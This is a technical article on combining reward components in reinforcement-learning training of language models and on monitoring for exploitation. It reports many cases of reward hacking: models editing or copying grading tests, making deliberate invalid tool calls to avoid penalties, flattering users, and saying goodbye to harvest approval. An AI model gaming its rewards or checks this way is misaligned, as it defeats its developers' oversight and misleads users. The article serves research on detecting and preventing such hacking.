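Meta ran an experiment much like the one missing from the GPT-4o case. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested the three resulting models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

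| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness's share of total weight | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness declined although its nominal weight never changed. Some of that may be an intended trade-off, since responses also became more cheerful and users gave more hearts. The model also said goodbye more often, which is harder to defend. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When the reward for hearts had a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only at that weight, but more than half of the increase in goodbyes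 had already happened at 0.1.

The heart model gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals because users dislike being refused. Filtering its training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract it. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights.

Unlike in the assistant's setup, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model never scored the responses that the heart model was rewarding. It could discourage unnecessary goodbyes only through behavior that carried over from other prompts. The experiment shows what happens when user approval takes a larger share of training, but a helpfulness score on the same responses might have limited the goodbyes more.

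### The collapse at step 1302

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failure in which the components are known in more detail. The model was a small search agent trained on one or a few GPUs, not a commercial product. It answered questions by searching a fixed collection of text, and its reward was

R = F1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions.

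F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the answer's words match those of the reference answer. Grounding rewards answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other terms penalize excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Correctness had a weight of 1, and the account gives the other weights only as symbols.

Verma writes that behavioural scores kept rising while accuracy fell from about step 1302, but the run's log shows accuracy falling earlier. Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8% at step 500 and 19.9% at step 1000, by which point the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%. According to the log, responses suddenly grew longer at step 1302 and were cut off at the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse recurred at step 1416.

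Even the earlier fall may be partly noise. Early evaluations in the project used only about 36 questions from each dataset. If these two averages came from six datasets of that size, a fall of seven points would be less than twice its standard error.

By step 1000 the agent was making only about one search per question. Some of the test questions need two or more, so the penalties on searching may have discouraged necessary searches. However, a run with the weights of all four behavioural terms set to zero also failed. That agent made many redundant searches, which none of the remaining terms penalised, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600.

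Verma blames the structure of the reward, because an agent can earn behavioural points without a correct answer, and argues that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere. The fix multiplies the four behavioural terms, whose sum we can call B, by a factor that depends on correctness:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·B

The factor is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore gets no reward for being well grounded. None of the penalties apply to it either, whether the model ran one search or twenty.

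The later comparisons only partly support the fix. When Verma removed the correctness factor in a later version, the agent did worse but did not collapse, so the plain sum does not always cause a collapse. Doubling the length limit had ruled out that limit as the cause of the collapse, but it had not ruled out unstable training in general.

Another experiment shows that adjusting weights can help. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on an outcome reward for the final result plus a process reward for its intermediate steps. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit. Reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem, because the agent was exploiting the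 process reward.

A technical report on a medical search agent, *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), describes a similar problem with an even simpler reward. One component scored the answer's correctness and the other its format. Format was only a small part of the reward, yet its score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without clearly improving. The agent had learned to collect the format points by giving some answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of space. When the developers gave credit for format only on correct answers, both scores rose.

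The component probably had so much influence despite its small weight because GRPO's standardization cancels that weight in groups with no correct answer. Under the new rule, every response in such a group scores zero, so the group has no effect on training.

### Flawed checks and down-weighted ones

Most published accounts of reward hacking describe flawed or missing checks rather than down-weighted ones. A down-weighted check gives the bad behaviour a low score but has too little influence to prevent it. A flawed check gives it a high score, and a missing check gives it no score. As with rubric criteria, raising the weight fixes only a down-weighted check.

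Suppose a coding model can edit the tests used to grade it. Its honest solutions pass 40% of the time, while tampering always produces a pass. If the tests have a weight of w, tampering earns 0.6w more on average than honest solutions do, and doubling the weight doubles this advantage.

*Kevin* (2025) reports that early versions of a model meant to write fast code for graphics processors often copied or called the reference implementation and received credit for a correct result. When all the other attempts in a group failed, standardization strongly reinforced the copies. The developers switched to a more capable starting model and gave zero reward to any response that used the reference library's functions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also found unexpected reward hacking while training its Composer 2.5 model on synthetic tasks with tests as the reward.

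A check can also be missing because of how developers process the data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training an earlier Composer model on the reactions of Cursor's users. The developers originally discarded responses with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded response could not earn a negative reward. Reweighting the reward components could not have fixed this, since discarded responses received no score from any of them. The developers fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

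In a second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

Reward models can have flaws too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training on its helpfulness reward model led to reward hacking and worse performance on complex reasoning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a faulty reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

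To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. A reward component can therefore change behaviour on prompts where it never applies. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

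The GPT-4o update probably combined two of these problems. The thumbs signal sometimes scored flattery too highly, and if OpenAI's assessment is right, the primary signal had too little influence left to correct this.

Outsiders can also recognize flawed and missing checks more easily than down-weighted ones. A transcript can show that a model copied the reference code, but detecting a down-weighted check requires the components' scores and weights, which companies seldom release. Many coding tasks also rely mainly on tests and have no second component that could have caught the tampering if it had been given more weight. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that down-weighting rarely causes harm.

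## Choosing how to combine the components

The developers of the assistant want the flattery rule to matter less without losing its protection. The simplest thing to try is cutting its weight to 0.1, which keeps the reward a sum of the component scores with fixed weights. Developers can also set a minimum average for a component, make one component a condition for credit on the others, adjust the weights during training, or leave components out at random.

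Li and colleagues tested several of these rules in the runs described earlier, which paired correctness with either a reward for brevity or a faulty check that rewarded negative answers. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems at the end of training.

| Rule | 1.7B model, brevity | 1.7B model, negative answers | 4B model, brevity | 4B model, negative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
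| Correctness only | 31.0% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Equal weights | 11.9% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 15.5% | 2.7% | 20.0% | 49.2% |
| Floor under the second reward | 12.7% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 3.5% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 12.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 3.7% |
| Second reward omitted at random | 16.6% | 2.8% | 20.3% | 48.8% |
| Second reward gated on correctness | 28.2% | 31.4% | 43.8% | 51.0% |

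Only the gate kept most of the accuracy in all four cases.

### A floor under one component

In constrained training, developers choose the lowest average score they will accept on a component, and the algorithm finds the weight. If τ is the floor and r̄ₘ is the component's average score in the latest batch, the reward and its weight are

R = R_others + ν·rₘ

ν ← max(0, ν + α(τ − r̄ₘ)).

The weight ν is called a Lagrange multiplier, and α sets how fast it changes. ν rises while the component is below its floor and falls, eventually to zero, while the component is above the floor.

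Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this method to composite reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, but they used it to stop component scores from rising too high. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), developers first find the score at which a component stops tracking an outside evaluation, then train the policy to reach that score while staying close to the starting model.

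Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between components shifts the point at which overoptimization begins. The covariance law suggests one reason. If two components each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, a small update on their sum raises each component 1.5 times as fast as an update on that component alone, and the update on the sum favours different responses. A limit found by training on one component may therefore be wrong once the others are added.

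*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied constraints to safety, with helpfulness as the quantity to maximize and harm as the quantity to limit.

Later results are less encouraging. Li and colleagues required the second reward to average at least 0.5, starting ν at 0.5 and setting α to 0.05. Once nearly every response earned that reward, ν fell by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per step and reached zero in about 20 steps. Training then continued on correctness alone, but both Qwen models ended up about as accurate as with equal weights.

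The floor protected brevity and negative answers, which didn't need protection. By the time ν reached zero, the policy had probably almost stopped writing full solutions, so few were left to reinforce. Short guesses that happened to be right still earned reward. The exception was brevity on the two Llama models, where accuracy stayed above 60%, compared with 76.6% for training on correctness alone.

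The natural choice, a minimum multiplier for correctness, might also have failed. When a group has no correct response, correctness adds nothing to any reward, however large its multiplier.

Lu and Jiang tested a Lagrangian method on competition mathematics. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it ended at an accuracy of about 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the plain weighted sum, but accuracy still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak.

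A floor works better for the flattery rule than for correctness, because the assistant can easily satisfy the rule. But a floor on the average still leaves gaps. Suppose the developers require an average rule score of 0.9, and 5% of prompts ask for feedback on creative writing. The assistant could flatter all of those writers and still average 0.95, so the multiplier would stay at zero. A separate floor for each kind of prompt would close this gap.

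The multiplier may also react too slowly. If 20% of responses flatter, it rises by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step, so it takes 36 steps to rise from zero to 0.18, the weight at which flattery no longer increases the total reward on the short story. A larger α would shorten the delay but make the multiplier more likely to overshoot and swing back and forth.

### Taking the lowest score

Another rule sets the reward to the lowest component score:

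R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

If the reward is the minimum of the components, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. With correctness and brevity, for example, only a response that is both correct and short earns any reward. Worst-case ensembles also take the minimum, but over several estimates of one quantity.

This removes the credit for short wrong answers, but a long correct solution also earns zero, which is why the results in the table are poor. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller Qwen model's responses and 0.3% of the larger one's were both correct and short. A lucky guess is an easy way to produce such a response, and after training the two models wrote about nine tokens per response.

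Taking the minimum did badly even at producing responses that were both correct and short, which is what it rewards. On the larger model, 20.5% of responses met both criteria, compared with 33.2% under the gated reward. The gated reward gives partial credit for long correct solutions, which the policy can later learn to shorten.

With the faulty check, the minimum rewards only correct negative answers, and only about 5% of problems have one. The smaller model's accuracy stalled at 21.5%, probably because most problems gave it nothing to learn from. The larger model learned to give negative answers to 76% of problems.

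In the short story example, taking the minimum gives the measured response a score of min(0.6, 1, 1) = 0.6 and the flattering response a score of min(0.9, 1, 0) = 0. This turns the rule against flattery into a veto on all flattery, which is the opposite of what the developers wanted when they cut the rule's weight.

### A gate on a trusted component

A gate gives credit for other components only when a chosen one is satisfied. Two of the search agents described earlier recovered after their developers added gates of this kind. Li and colleagues' version, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), calls the chosen component the anchor. If a is the anchor's score and the other components have scores rₖ and weights λₖ, the reward is

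R = a · (1 + Σ λₖrₖ) / (1 + Σ λₖ).

With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only other component and λ = 1, a correct short response earns 1, a correct long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0 at any length. In a group with no correct response, every reward is zero, so no update follows. Hard problems therefore no longer train the model to favor brevity over correctness, as they did under the weighted sum.

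On Qwen3-4B with a reward for brevity, TAG reached a pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four responses is correct) of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the equally weighted sum and 0.634 for correctness alone. Its responses were 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training. On programming tasks with a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, TAG's pass@4 was 0.595, compared with 0.350 for the sum and 0.593 for correctness alone, and its programs ran about 11% faster than those from correctness-only training.

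The choice of λ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B with the brevity component, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ went from 0.25 to 4. A gate can still lower accuracy. On the two Llama models, TAG with the brevity component ended at 65.7% and 62.7%, while correctness-only training reached 76.6% on both.

### Choosing the anchor

Li and colleagues select the anchor by experiment. They train a copy of the starting model on each component alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved. The component that moved its copy least becomes the anchor. They reason that a component with a shortcut pulls the policy towards behaviour the starting model almost never showed.

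The measure is the KL divergence per token, computed on the trained copy's own responses. Computing it on the starting model's responses can miss the shortcut, because those responses rarely contain it. On Qwen3-4B, the recommended measure gave 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The reverse calculation gave 0.15 and 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor. With the recommended measure, the procedure chose correctness as the anchor in every setting tested.

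It might choose a worse anchor for the assistant. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, a copy trained until it always shows a behaviour has moved by −ln q, where q is how often the starting model showed that behaviour. Suppose the starting model flatters in 1% of its responses and answers correctly in half. Training on the flattery rule alone eliminates flattery and moves the model by −ln 0.99 = 0.01. Training on correctness alone moves it by 0.69, and training on approval alone, which leads to constant flattery, moves it by 4.6. The flattery rule therefore becomes the anchor, and any response that contains flattery earns zero.

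If the starting model flatters 60% of the time, the figures are 0.92 for the rule, 0.69 for correctness and 0.51 for approval. Approval would then become the anchor, although it is the least trustworthy of the three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. They also assume that at least one component has no rare shortcut. Developers who already know which component to trust should choose that one.

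A sound anchor can still be the wrong one for a particular exploit. Both responses to the short story are correct, so a gate on correctness lets both through, and the choice between them again depends on the weights of approval and the rule. A better gate would target the error in the approval score. Let d be 0 if the response contains undeserved praise and 1 otherwise, and set

R = 0.6 · d · approval + 0.3 · correctness + 0.1 · rule.

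If the story is mediocre, the flattering response earns 0.30 and the measured one earns 0.76. If the story is exceptional, the praise is deserved, so the flattering response earns 0.84 and the measured one still earns 0.76. The developers get the warmth they wanted with the rule's weight still at 0.1, but the result depends entirely on the judge that supplies d.

Gates also slow learning on hard prompts, because many groups contain no response that receives any reward. Training may then need easier prompts or larger groups.

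### Weights that favour lagging components

Instead of choosing a weight once, developers can let a controller change it during training. Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), which favours components that are low, unstable or no longer improving. For component i, let μᵢ be the running average of its score, σᵢ its standard deviation and Δᵢ the latest change in μᵢ. If μ̄ is the mean of all K running averages, the priority and weight are

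Uᵢ = s(k₁(μ̄ − μᵢ)) × (1 + λσᵢ/μᵢ) × s(−k₂Δᵢ)

wᵢ = K·Uᵢ / Σ Uⱼ,

where s(z) = ln(1 + e^z) and k₁, k₂ and λ are settings. In the mathematics experiments, k₁ and k₂ were 5 and λ was 1.

Suppose accuracy, format and length are each scored 0 or 1, and their averages are steady at 0.3 for accuracy and 0.95 for each of the others. AMRP changes the weights, which all started at 1, to 2.67 for accuracy and 0.17 each for format and length. It cuts the format and length weights by more than 80% because those components were doing well.

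On Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy from 37.5 under equal weights to 60.7, but lowered the format score from 94.4 to 70.2 and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3. The format score fell mostly on harder problems, which need long solutions that often hit the token limit. It fell from 96.6 to 93.2 on MATH-500 and from 93.4 to 42.7 on AIME, where more than half of the responses no longer had the required format.

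The gains also varied widely between models. On the ELI5 questions, AMRP raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness from 14.8 to 65.3, but raised Qwen3-4B's only from 18.0 to 23.5. These are single runs tested on 200 questions.

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with two simpler controllers, one of which gives more weight to whichever component scores lowest. When they used that controller with PPO, the format score fell from 25.6 before training to 2.4 at the end, even though the controller should have given format more weight as its score fell. One likely reason is that almost no responses had the right format by then, so there were few correct examples for a larger weight to reinforce.

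### How relief can become neglect

AMRP could do more harm to a component like the flattery rule, which has a high score because it works. Suppose the rule averages 0.99, approval 0.65 and correctness 0.60, the approval scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and all these values are constant. AMRP allows unequal starting priorities, so suppose they are in the assistant's original ratio of 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.3. With the mathematics settings, the formula gives approval a weight of 1.51, correctness 1.30 and the rule 0.18.

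When the weights are rescaled so that approval is back at 0.6, the rule's weight is 0.07. The controller has cut it below the 0.1 that the developers chose, and well below the 0.18 needed on the short story. Nobody chose this reduction, and nothing in the rule's score suggests a problem.

As flattery spreads, the rule's average falls and AMRP gives it more weight. If the other averages stay the same, the rule's weight returns to the equivalent of 0.18 only when about 17% of responses contain flattery. This kind of controller allows some of the behaviour before it acts, which may be acceptable for a little flattery but not for dangerous advice.

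Developers can avoid this by keeping rarely triggered safeguards out of the controller and giving them a fixed weight, or at least a minimum one.

### Weights that respond to covariance

Lu and Jiang's controller, COVER, acts on the covariance between a component's score and the advantage that each response receives. By the covariance law, a component with a negative covariance is about to decline. COVER keeps a running average c̄ of this covariance and compares it with a target c*:

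w ← w · exp(η · max(0, c* − c̄)),

where η sets the speed. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

In the mathematics experiments with COVER on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Accuracy also fell less from its peak, by 0.101 instead of 0.149, but the conciseness score dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. A target of 0.15 made no clear difference. For targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the accuracy weight rose at every step, and with the highest target it ended at 74% of the total weight. At these settings COVER acted more like a fixed schedule than an adaptive one, and a larger accuracy weight from the start might have produced some of the same gain.

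COVER works best when a component declines gradually. On the MBPP programming tasks, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER and by 0.141 without it. COVER neither prevented nor reversed the sudden collapse in coverage on the XSum summaries, where the covariance gave little warning. On a 7B model, only one of the tested targets both reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and ended above the plain sum.

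A saturated component poses the opposite problem from AMRP. If almost no responses flatter, the rule's covariance is close to zero. If the target is any higher, COVER keeps raising the rule's weight, which could make the assistant colder than before. A target of zero avoids that, but COVER then acts only after the rule's average score has begun to fall.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights using each component's own gradient, which takes more computation than COVER. In Lu and Jiang's tests, this method avoided the fall in accuracy that the plain sum caused on Qwen3-1.7B, but accuracy still fell on the Qwen2.5 models, from 0.67 to 0.51 on the 7B version.

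### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubrics with dozens of criteria allow a different approach. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria at each training step and score the response on the rest:

R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ.

This is the usual rubric score with an added switch mₖ, which is 1 if criterion k is kept and 0 if it is left out. All responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Each step uses a new selection of criteria.

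A fixed cut to one criterion's weight lowers its influence at every step, so an exploit that is rewarded at one step is still rewarded at the next. Random omission treats all criteria alike. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, a response's expected advantage, before standardization, is (1 − f) times its advantage under the full rubric, so on average no criterion loses influence relative to the others.

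What changes is the noise, whose variance is

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where δₖ is the difference between the response's score on criterion k and the group average. Suppose one response beats the average by 5 points on a single criterion, while another gains 1 point on each of five. With f = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 2.5. The standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and 1.1 for the second. Training gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from one trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized". Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

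They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored responses to separate benchmarks. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| About 60% | 27.7 | Not tested |

Leaving criteria out slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out and 21.5 points with the full rubric.

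The science gain is large, but the medical gain could be noise. Most settings were run only once. The one setting run twice, a 4B model with half the criteria left out, had medical scores of 23.1 and 26.2, and that difference is larger than the medical gain in the table.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method because if two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has an even chance of being left out, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and omitting each group as a unit. In their main comparisons, this raised scores from the stronger judge by 0.8 to 2.8 points compared with omitting each criterion independently. The largest gain was on the 4B medical model, but comparing the earlier runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

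They also tested a method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which responses to a prompt differ most. It scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, below the full rubric's 28.2. They suggest that the method concentrated training on the criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

Random omission did much worse in Li and colleagues' experiments, where correctness always counted and the second reward dropped out of half the groups. Its accuracies in the opening table are all within about one percentage point of those for fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1. When they trained on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, its accuracy ended at 1.6% and 1.8% on the two Qwen models, the same as the plain sum, while TAG reached 25.5% and 45.2%.

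The two sets of results are compatible. With only two rewards, omission leaves the shortcut fully rewarded in the groups that keep the second reward. A medical rubric in Yang and colleagues' data has about 30 criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion usually competes with many other criteria.

The assistant has three components, so it is closer to Li and colleagues' experiment. Randomly omitting a single component is much like cutting its weight. If the assistant's developers kept the rule's weight at 0.3 but counted the rule in only a third of groups, its average weight would be 0.1, and on the short story two out of three groups would reward flattery.

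For long rubrics, Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they haven't tested this.

### Matching the rule to the situation

| Situation | Rule to try first | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The components support each other, or the new weight stays well above the critical weight | Fixed weighted sum | Conflicts that appear later in training |
| One component is essential and reliable, and the policy sometimes satisfies it | Gate on that component | Flaws in the gate, and slow learning where few responses pass it |
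| A component corrects a known error in another, as the flattery rule does for approval | Gate on a direct check for the error, applied to the flawed component | Mistakes by the new check |
| A component is easy to satisfy, and developers know the lowest acceptable average | Floor with a Lagrange multiplier, set separately for each kind of prompt | Violations concentrated within one kind of prompt, and delays before the weight rises |
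| Every component is a strict requirement, and many responses already meet them all | Lowest score | Little credit for partial progress, and lucky guesses on hard prompts |
| A component that is hard to earn declines gradually | COVER with a positive target | Sudden collapses, and losses on easier components |
| A component guards against rare but serious behaviour | Fixed weight above the critical weight, outside any adaptive controller | Behaviour that the component fails to detect |
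| A long rubric has many overlapping criteria | Random omission of 30% to 50%, with duplicates grouped | Tricks that satisfy many criteria at once, and concerns that the rubric leaves out |

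## Monitoring components with little or no weight

Whichever combination rule developers choose, some behaviour stays open to exploitation, and the combined reward is a poor way to detect it. Suppose that after developers cut the flattery rule's weight from 0.3 to 0.1, its average score falls from 0.99 to 0.59, approval rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and correctness stays at 0.60. The rule's lower score reduces the combined reward by 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, and the higher approval raises it by 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. The combined reward therefore rises from 0.669 to 0.689, although about 41% of responses now flatter the user. At the old weight, the same changes would have lowered the combined reward by 0.06.

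The problem is almost as hard to see in a chart of weighted scores, because the rule's line drops only from 0.099 to 0.059. A component with zero weight doesn't appear in either chart, and the training code may skip scoring it to save money.

### What to record

Developers should log the raw score of every component, including those with zero weight. If a component uses an expensive judge, they can score only a sample of the responses. For example, a run that generates eight responses to each of 256 prompts at each step produces 51,200 responses in 25 steps, so a judge that scores 1,200 of them scores about 2% of the total.

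Before cutting a component's weight, developers should record a baseline by scoring the current policy on a fixed set of prompts kept out of training. They should do this at least twice, with fresh responses each time, to see how much the scores vary when nothing has changed, and they should save the responses. If they have enough compute, they should also continue a second run from the same checkpoint with the old reward weights, because some scores would have drifted even without the cut.

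Averages over all prompts can hide a large change in a few of them. If 5% of prompts ask for feedback on creative writing, and the share of those responses that contain flattery rises from 0.5% to about 20%, the overall rate rises only from 0.5% to about 1.5%. Results should be available for each type of prompt, especially the types where the component used to have the most influence.

The covariance between a component and the update can give an earlier warning than the component's average. For a rule that scores 0 or 1, it has a simple form. Advantages average zero within each group, so

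Cov(rule, advantage) = −(violation rate) × (average advantage of the violating responses).

The second factor, the average advantage of the violating responses, shows whether training is making violations more or less common, even while they are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 responses flatter but their average advantage is +1.5, training is making flattery more common, and the rule's score will probably fall soon. Lu and Jiang prove that the covariance law still holds under clipping as long as clipping removes less of the gradient than the component's margin of improvement, so their controller tracks the covariance with the clipped advantage. The sign of the average advantage can change during training, so the developers should track it throughout the run.

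The last item on the list is a held-out judge, whose scores never enter the reward. At each checkpoint, the judge compares new responses with saved responses to the same prompts. It sees them in random order and doesn't see any component's score. No other item on the list can detect a fault that no component measures.

### How many responses to score

Suppose 0.5% of responses violated the flattery rule before the cut, and the developers want to notice if the rate reaches 1.5%. They accept a 1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint and want a 90% chance of catching a real rise (the test's power). If p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, the usual approximation for the number of responses is

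n = [(2.33√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The values 2.33 and 1.28 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 1% and 90%. With these rates, n is about 1,020. This approximation is slightly low because violation counts are small whole numbers. An exact calculation gives about 1,200 responses, with an alarm at 13 or more violations.

Several things change the answer:

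- If the baseline rate is itself an estimate from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 2,600 responses.
- A bigger rise is much easier to detect. About 135 responses are enough to catch a rise from 0.5% to 5%.
- Sampling the right prompts helps most of all. In the example in which flattery spread only among creative writers, 20 responses to writing prompts, with an alarm at two flattering ones, would catch the rise 93% of the time with a false alarm rate below 0.5%.
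- Several responses to one prompt are worth less than the same number spread over different prompts. With eight responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 1,020 responses carry about as much information as 330 independent ones.

Finding no violations in a sample does not rule out rare ones. If 1% of responses contained a violation, a sample of 300 would still have none about 5% of the time. Zero violations in 300 responses therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no violations. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated their policies on 300 prompts every 25 steps, which is plenty for tracking an average score over thousands of criteria but could easily miss a rare and serious fault.

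### False alarms across many criteria

A reward with 30 criteria needs 30 tests at every checkpoint. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a given checkpoint is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Over 20 checkpoints, the developers should expect about six false alarms. If they get an alarm every few checkpoints and find nothing wrong each time, they will soon stop investigating.

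One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 1% false alarm rate among 30 criteria raises the approximate sample size from 1,020 to 1,570, and dividing it among all 600 tests in the run raises it to about 2,010. Another remedy needs less scoring because it draws a second sample only when a criterion raises an alarm, and action follows only if the second sample raises it too. This reduces the false alarm rate for each test to 0.01%, or 0.06 expected false alarms in the whole run. It also lowers power, since a real rise to 1.5% would raise both alarms only about 81% of the time, but a rise that persists can still be detected at the next checkpoint.

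A different test is needed for slow rises, one that pools responses from several checkpoints. With four checkpoints of 1,200 responses each, it can detect a rise from 0.5% to about 0.9%, which a test on a single checkpoint would usually miss.

The right threshold depends on the criterion. A late alarm does little harm for a formatting preference, but for a criterion against dangerous medical advice, the developers may prefer to read every flagged response and accept the false alarms.

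### Whether the new credit is genuine

So far the scorer has been right and the weight too small. A component's score can also rise because the policy has found responses that fool its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate measures how often this happens. It considers only the criteria that the policy has just learned to satisfy:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three judges on a separate panel reject it, and 0 otherwise. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40, and the ones the panel unanimously rejects account for 26 of that, the rate is 65%.

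| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies therefore didn't exploit the weak judge any less.

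The trend in this rate is more informative than its level. Even two samples from an unchanged policy would differ on some criteria, and the training judge would credit some of these differences by mistake, so the rate would be above zero without any learning. Developers could measure this baseline by comparing two sets of responses from the starting model. The rate also misses errors on which the panel is divided, because a rejection counts only if all three panel judges agree.

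Because the formula for the exploitation rate uses weights, a criterion with a tiny weight hardly affects the rate, just as it hardly affects the reward. To monitor neglected components, the developers should also compute a separate, unweighted rate for each component. This rate would not reveal open flattery after the cut, because the rule correctly gives no credit for it. It would be more useful for approval and correctness, whose scores are meant to rise.

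Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the mix of judging errors barely changed during training, so reading the false credits from an early checkpoint gives a fair idea of what to look for later.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of strong judges at every checkpoint is expensive. The self-internalization gap, from the same paper, needs only the policy. The idea is to measure how differently the policy behaves when it can see the rubric. For each prompt, the policy writes 10 responses with the rubric in its system prompt. The developers then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response, first without the rubric in view and then with it:

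Δ = average of [log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it].

If the two averages are −0.70 and −0.50, Δ is −0.20. On average Δ can't be above zero, and it moves towards zero as the policy starts to write as if it were following the rubric without being told to.

In all four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. Two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. The training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so there was never a reason to stop earlier based on that score. On the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, Δ and the panel's score peaked together at step 250 for the 7B policy and step 200 for the 14B policy. For the 32B policy, Δ peaked at step 325 and the panel's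 score at step 400.

Δ could also move towards zero if the policy got worse at following a rubric it could see. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the runs with the weaker judge and found that the panel's scores for responses written with the rubric stayed high and steady, between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine.

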